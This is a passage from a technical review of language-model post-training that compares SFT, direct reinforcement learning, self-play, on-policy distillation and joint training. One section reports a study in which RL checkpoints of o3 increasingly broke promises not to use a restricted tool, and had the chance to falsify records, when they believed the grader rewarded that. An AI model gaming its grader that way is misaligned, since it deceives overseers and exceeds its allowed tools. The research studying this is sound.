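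*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives some support to sharpening, though it covers only one small model on one simple task. It examined 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model during reinforcement learning on arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors hardly changed, and the only detectable change was concentrated at the final answer.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning adds depends on the starting model. If the model already writes complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has every necessary skill but rarely combines them, training may teach the combination, which would be a real gain. Qu describes an earlier experiment in which models first learned two functions $f$ and $g$ separately, then learned to compute $f(g(x))$ through reinforcement learning.

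Qu tested the limits of this on three small models with artificial tasks. Some checkpoints could carry out every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Training on a modest number of demonstrations of complete solutions made later reinforcement learning effective. Both sides of the dispute can accept this result, which agrees with the theory of coverage.

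### What pre-training already supplies

A model that skips SFT can still have seen demonstrations during pre-training. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's pre-training text included some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them on purpose. The text also contained a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning. R1-Zero may have built on reasoning patterns that the base model had already learned to imitate.

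Bansal and colleagues tested the importance of such text by trying two ways to improve the weak results on MATH. They trained a model four times as large on the same 50 billion tokens, which raised the scores before and after direct RL but did not increase the gain from direct RL. They also trained another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion more tokens of mathematics and reasoning. Direct RL then helped much more and matched SFT. The added text included conversational solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so this model had in effect received demonstrations during pre-training.

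Even the wording that people take as a sign of discovery can come from pre-training. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" when R1-Zero began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced this word through the training of 120 models and checkpoints. In 18 direct RL runs from base models that hardly ever used "wait", accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, 13 of 14 such models began to use it.

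In OLMo 3, the word became common during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which developers use more specialised text. Its rate rose from 0.04 to about 4 per 1,000 tokens, and direct reinforcement learning (RL) later raised it to almost 13. RL can therefore greatly strengthen an inherited habit, but it rarely created this one. A model may still check its work without using the word. The large gains in accuracy partly reflect learning the expected answer format. One 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but Kou and colleagues note that its base model scored poorly with the prompt they used.

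### Direct RL in released models

Few developers rely on direct RL alone for a finished assistant. Xiaomi's MiMo models allow a comparison on the same base. In Kou and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the base model scored 65.8%, compared with 76.4% after direct RL, 85.6% after SFT, and 87.6% after SFT followed by RL. The amounts of training may have differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure of SFT's value, but demonstrations clearly helped this model.

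The largest attempt to avoid human demonstrations still included an SFT stage. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) began training a 1-trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning directly on the base model. The method rewarded long correct answers more strongly, and the reasoning became repetitive and too long. The researchers then sampled several answers to each problem, kept the shortest correct one and had the model remove redundant parts. They fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened answers and resumed reinforcement learning.

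The demonstrations in this recipe came from a trained version of the same base model, so they should largely avoid teaching it to state facts that only a stronger teacher knows. Tang and colleagues found that the training first let the model solve new problems and then mostly made it more reliable on them. They therefore see widening and sharpening as successive phases.

Other developers keep demonstrations but move some of them earlier in training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-training recipe from NVIDIA for models that write software. About a tenth of the text is records of AI agents at work, and most of the rest is ordinary material from software projects. One purpose is to keep SFT short, because the researchers had seen long SFT reduce later gains from reinforcement learning.

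In an early experiment, mid-training raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 59.7% to 63.5%. Mid-training without the agent records raised it only to 60.5%. The models were scored after SFT, so the experiment shows that the earlier demonstrations helped, but not that they prepared the model better for reinforcement learning.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise places SFT before large-scale reinforcement learning. Beam, an openly released 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, generated more than 100 million attempts during four weeks of training. The report states that Beam's abilities were still improving as its developers added computation.

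Direct RL is riskier when the reward comes from preferences. In Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiments, it produced usable assistants, but starting from an SFT model produced better ones. DeepSeek used preference rewards only after two rounds of SFT, and only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

That final stage raised R1's AlpacaEval score by 25 points and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6% to 92.3%. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may have come from training and testing on similar criteria, because DeepSeek had used that test's judging format to create comparisons for its reward model. For tasks without a reliable checker, DeepSeek used human annotation to create demonstrations and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A model that needs millions of attempts to become useful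 would have many opportunities to learn the wrong behavior from a faulty reward model.

### Character without demonstrations

Demonstrations also let developers choose how an assistant behaves when several answers are equally correct. Without them, its tone, honesty about uncertainty and response to conflicting instructions depend on pre-training and whatever the reward reinforces.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how unrewarded traits spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

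$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ measures the trait in an answer and $w$ is the weight that selection gives the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers sound overconfident, and these are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If one round of training reweights answers in proportion to their rate of success, the overconfident share rises to about 23%, even though the checker ignores tone. Over many rounds, the trait could become dominant.

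In the paper's toy experiment, reinforcement learning made traits more common if they correlated with reward and less common if they correlated with failure. It could not change how often a trait appeared if no answer displayed it. Demonstrations can therefore influence character by introducing a desirable trait before reinforcement learning begins, but they don't stop reinforcement learning from reducing that trait if it makes correct answers less likely.

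Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly stresses that the tendencies a model has before heavy reinforcement learning affect which tendencies are strengthened. These early tendencies can come from pre-training and mid-training as well as SFT, so developers could try to establish a character without a separate demonstration stage. Anthropic's experiments with a smaller model fit this view, since the versions that started out better aligned remained so through later reinforcement learning.

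### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

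When helping users and pleasing the grader favour the same answer, a model's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it is aiming for. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

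| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have given a reassuring result. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar change in a test where the model could falsify regulatory records.

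The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between other authorities changed much less, which suggests that training made them more sensitive to the grader in particular.

Fine-tuning on invented documents can change more than one belief. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The trend also varied between tasks and comes from a single training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

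The experiment also does not show that skipping SFT causes the problem, because it did not compare runs with and without demonstrations. SFT can teach the same fault. Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train a model to please graders, to check that their measurement could detect this preference, and it did. Preference learning carries a similar risk, since a reward model is also a grader.

Demonstrations of honest behaviour might make grader-pleasing rarer at the start of reinforcement learning, but they may not stop it from taking over later. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning favours reasoning about the reward, because that strategy works across many tasks. In the model, making such reasoning rarer before training only raises the amount of variety needed for it to take over.

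## Keeping the demonstrations but learning from them differently

Demonstrations remain the most direct way to teach a model something it rarely does by itself, so developers may prefer to keep them but change how the model learns from them. The model can contrast the demonstrations with its own answers, learn from a teacher that scores what it writes, or train on demonstrations and rewards in the same stage. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics and other tests with known answers, and only a few experiments use preference comparisons.

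### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from robotics, looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied it to language models. They took the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, and looked for the reward $r_\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable under that policy. The gradient has two parts:

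$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part makes the demonstrations more likely, and the second makes the model's own answers less likely. This looks like learning from comparisons, although nobody has compared any answers.

The second part averages to zero, however, because a model's probabilities add up to one. With fresh samples at every step, the average update is therefore the same as in SFT. The two practical algorithms differ from SFT for other reasons. One trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the model's answers, then uses that model as the reward for reinforcement learning. The other uses DPO's logistic loss and draws new answers only occasionally, so it lowers the probability of answers from an older version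 of the model.

Limiting the size of the reward also affects how much probability the model shifts to the demonstrated answers. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and the only demonstration shows the third. SFT eventually raises that answer's probability to 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the inverse method stops at 58% when β = 1, but goes above 99.9% when β = 0.1. The KL penalty therefore preserves some variety only if it is strong.

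Li, Li and colleagues trained small Pythia models on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one, much as in Hong and colleagues' pilot. The models trained with the two inverse methods favoured the preferred reply. Contrasting demonstrations with a model's own answers can thus supply some of the negative feedback that SFT lacks.

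The improvement on general benchmarks was small. The second algorithm raised a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's average over six tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while ordinary SFT left it unchanged. For Zephyr's 7-billion-parameter SFT model, the best of four settings raised the average from 59.5% to 61.0%, and the other three raised it to between 59.9% and 60.7%.

### Self-play and its ceiling

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, the best-known method of this kind. An SFT model first answers the prompts in the demonstration data it was trained on. It is then trained with the DPO loss, using the demonstration as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the previous version of the model as the reference policy. The improved model writes new answers for the next round.

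An example from the SPIN paper shows how SPIN can correct a fault that SFT leaves behind. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the SFT model invented precise percentages. The demonstration noted its lack of current data and named buses as historically the most popular choice. SPIN would make the invented statistics less likely relative to this more cautious answer.

SPIN started from Zephyr's SFT model and used 50,000 of its demonstrations. It raised the average on the same six benchmarks from 58.1% to 63.2%, and the MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the original data either didn't help or made the model worse. Chen, Deng and colleagues report that SPIN's results were comparable to those of DPO, which used 62,000 additional preference pairs. Li, Li and colleagues ran SPIN for two rounds on the same model and got a smaller gain, from 59.5% to 61.0%. Their own method's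 best result was also 61.0%.

SPIN has no judge and always treats the demonstration as better than the model's answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that its objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are poor, the model's answers at that optimum will be poor too. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, large models outperformed the small model that had written their demonstrations. SPIN would have trained those large models to prefer the small model's answers, whereas in iterative label refinement a judge chooses which answer to keep.

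*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as a game between two players. One looks for a reward that separates demonstrations from the model's answers, and the other changes the model to earn more of that reward. When the model's answer is at least as good as the demonstration, the comparison is ambiguous or wrong, and the first player can overfit to it. SPIN sets no limit on how large the reward can grow.

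Their remedy is to penalise large rewards. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution of demonstrations and $c$ is the strength of the penalty, the best reward becomes

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_D(y\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. An answer that demonstrators give three times as often as the model earns half the maximum, and an answer that both give equally often earns nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods. Their theory assumes that the model can represent the demonstrators' behaviour exactly, as Foster and colleagues' analysis of imitation did.

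Two more papers found SPIN unstable over repeated rounds. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes this to the objective, under which any policy can become optimal. For instance, the loss provides no training signal when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration. *SPACE* (2025) uses a different loss and proves that training with it converges stably to the distribution of the demonstrations. This makes training more reliable, but the quality of the demonstrations still limits how good the model can get.

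### A teacher that scores the student's own text

When the demonstrations come from a stronger model, developers can use that model as more than a source of text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

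Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and writes it. The token's score is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the teacher gives the token 0.6, the score is +0.18. If the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is −6.2. The student therefore learns where its answer went wrong, which a preference between two whole answers doesn't show.

This directly addresses compounding errors because the student gets feedback on the situations its own mistakes create, as in DAgger. *TMS* (2026) points out that the gap between the demonstrations and the model's own writing can also change during training, because the demonstrations stay fixed while the model is updated. It proposes a form of on-policy SFT that needs no reward.

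On-policy distillation is also closely related to RLHF. Its loss, summed over tokens, is the KL divergence between the student's distribution over complete answers and the teacher's, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)$. The RLHF objective is a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, as shown in the derivation of the best policy. Distillation therefore minimizes the same kind of divergence as RLHF, with the teacher in place of the ideal policy $\pi^*$.

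SFT on the teacher's text minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)$, which is large when the student gives low probability to text the teacher would write. A small student that can't reproduce all of the teacher's behaviour may therefore put probability on answers the teacher would never give. On-policy distillation penalises those answers, so the student may learn only one of the teacher's good approaches. That could make the student more reliable but leave less variety for later reinforcement learning.

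On-policy distillation is also slow to teach behaviour that the student rarely shows. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the better one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.5, SFT on the teacher's text raises that token's logit with an average strength of 0.499. On-policy distillation raises it with a strength of 0.007, about 70 times less. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, reports that demonstrations can introduce ways of solving problems that a model would not reliably find otherwise, and SFT keeps its advantage in these cases. A short SFT stage followed by on-policy distillation would combine the strengths of the two methods.

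In self-distillation, the teacher is usually the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or a set of principles. Anthropic's context distillation applied this idea to text written by people, while the on-policy version uses answers the student generates. Because the teacher and student have the same knowledge, any new knowledge has to come from the prompt.

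The open Apertus 1.5 models are a recent example. According to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), both models went through SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model, but not the 70-billion-parameter one, then went through self-distillation policy optimisation to align it with the project's published charter. The project has also released the 8-billion-parameter model's DPO checkpoint, so researchers can test the effect of this last stage directly by comparing the model before and after it. Comparing the two finished models can't isolate that effect because they also differ in size.

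### Demonstrations as hints

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations only to help the model find its own solutions. The method, RGPO, is for problems whose answers a program can check. The model first tries each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, the next pass through the data adds the opening part of a reference solution to a second prompt. Each further failure adds a little more of it, and a success removes one part.

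RGPO keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than all of the model's unaided attempts. It then runs SFT on that answer with the hint removed from the prompt, so the model learns to solve the problem without help. Reinforcement learning on the unaided attempts continues at the same time.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of unaided attempts and 20% of hinted ones. Sixteen unaided attempts have a 15% chance of including a correct answer, while eight unaided and eight hinted attempts together have an 85% chance. With eight unaided attempts per pass, the hints shrink on average once the model's unaided success rate exceeds about 8.3%, because above that rate a group of eight is more likely than not to include a correct answer.

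Phan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with two possible responses, the time their hint-based method needs to learn a rare solution grows with the logarithm of the solution's rarity, while the time ordinary GRPO needs grows in proportion to it. The proof assumes that strong hints work with at least some fixed probability. They also report that the method outperforms GRPO-style training on language and image tasks. Applying it to preferences would require a reward model to identify which hinted answers are better, and the reward model might accept answers that only look better.

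### When the second stage undoes the first

Changing the loss doesn't prevent later training from erasing what the demonstrations taught. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied this problem with DPO. They measured success by a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

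They prove that, for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other never comes close to the best value of this sum, however long both stages last. The proof covers models in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed, bounded features. It also assumes that DPO comes first and SFT second, the reverse of the usual order. It shows that a lasting conflict between the two losses is possible, but doesn't establish that one occurs in typical assistants.

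The proposed remedy, ALRIGHT, randomly takes either a DPO step, with probability λ, or an SFT step. In the same simple setting, its distance from the best value shrinks to zero as training continues. A variant called MAXRIGHT weights each loss's distance from its own optimum and trains on the loss with the larger weighted distance.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from HH-RLHF and on instructions answered by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those in HH-RLHF's test data.

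| Method | 25% preference training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The joint methods won by a wide margin and did about as well as sequential training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Calculating both losses at every step took up to 58% longer, while the alternating methods added little time. This is the most direct evidence that joint training can help with preferences. But the sequential models are a surprisingly weak baseline, and their win rate fell when preference training increased from half of the total to three quarters. The two datasets also differ in style, which makes forgetting more likely than with matching data.

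Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, make a broader claim, that each stage necessarily harms the other. Their first theorem assumes that the SFT model matches the demonstrations perfectly and that reinforcement learning finds the exact best policy under the KL penalty. The SFT loss then rises by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}[r(x,y)]\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})\big]\ \ge 0$$

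A model that matches the demonstrations perfectly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change must raise it. Suppose half the demonstrations give a good answer with reward 1 and half give a bad one with reward 0. At β = 1, reinforcement learning improves the model by raising the good answer's share from 50% to 73%, but the SFT loss rises by 0.12. When demonstrations contain faults, training such a model not to reproduce them must increase its loss on those demonstrations.

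Niu and colleagues' second theorem is that SFT after reinforcement learning must lower the reward. It assumes that reinforcement learning has reached a local maximum of the reward, that moving away from this maximum lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, and that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. Assuming all this is close to assuming the conclusion. The assumptions also don't describe training with a KL penalty, which deliberately stops short of the highest reward. Without these assumptions, the paper shows only that a small SFT update can't raise the reward by much.

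They tested both orders by training Qwen3 0.6B to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a task with checkable answers. When SFT came first, the SFT loss rose as soon as reinforcement learning began and eventually exceeded the base model's. When reinforcement learning came first, SFT then reduced the model's accuracy to about 67%, below the base model's 69%. Training on correct labels would normally improve a classifier, so this drop may reflect a problem with the SFT run rather than a conflict between the two stages.

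### Faulty baselines and the standard recipe

Problems in SFT runs have skewed the results of larger studies too. In reasoning research, many papers report that training on demonstrations and rewards together beats SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces much of that advantage to errors in the SFT baselines.

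They examined five methods. LUFFY adds expert solutions to the answers that GRPO compares, while ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems the model can't solve. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue. HPT switches to SFT whenever every attempt at a problem fails, and SRFT applies both the SFT and reinforcement learning losses to each batch. *SRFT* (Fu et al., 2026) reports a 9.0% improvement on mathematics over reinforcement learning without any SFT, rather than over the standard recipe.

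The most damaging error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, developers often split a batch into smaller parts and add up the gradients from each. When the optimiser ran on the CPU, it received only the first part's gradients, so the model learned from a fraction of each batch. The error dates from September 2024 and affected several popular training programs, including OpenRLHF.

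OpenRLHF also averaged the loss incorrectly. It calculated an average for each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the first counts ten times as much.

To measure the effects separately, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each correction, using three random seeds. The average over six benchmarks was 48.3 with both errors, 49.1 after correcting the averaging, 53.4 after correcting the optimiser and 54.0 after correcting both. Training with separate SFT code that had neither error gave 53.8. The mixed methods didn't use DeepSpeed, so its error weakened only the baselines.

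SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate one-tenth of what the other studies used. SFT averaged 48.3 when Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings and 53.8 when they used their own settings. Against the stronger baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT alone fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

They then ran the full standard recipe. Every method used the same base model, the same 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the same tests. The standard runs used three seeds for both stages. LUFFY and ReLIFT were each run once, with new code, and the figures for the other three methods come from their developers' papers.

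| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The standard recipe led in mathematics on both models. LUFFY's developers had reported 50.1 rather than 46.3, but even that score is below corrected SFT alone. Extra computation doesn't explain the result, because a version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, at a higher learning rate, still averaged 55.6 in mathematics and used about half as much computation as LUFFY.

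The difference was largest on Llama, which was pre-trained on less mathematics than Qwen's specialised model. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning. With LUFFY or ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30%, as the theory of coverage would suggest.

SRFT still beat the standard recipe by 2.6 points on subjects outside mathematics. On Llama, the three methods whose scores came from earlier papers had used a simpler prompt format. Limozin and colleagues also could not confirm exactly how the developers of ReLIFT and HPT had trained their SFT baselines.

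The results still shift the burden of proof. Liu and colleagues, who showed that prolonged SFT can weaken later reinforcement learning, also cite these results as evidence that a carefully controlled two-stage pipeline is a strong baseline. The two findings are compatible because careful SFT includes stopping before it weakens the reinforcement learning that follows.

Limozin and colleagues tested mixed training as an alternative to SFT, so adding a mixed stage after a correct SFT stage might still help. Bansal and colleagues' averaged updates, for example, widened the range of problems a model could solve. All of this evidence comes from mathematics tasks with checkable rewards. Fernando and colleagues' results with DPO point the other way, and rerunning their comparison with an equally careful sequential baseline would show how much of their advantage remains.
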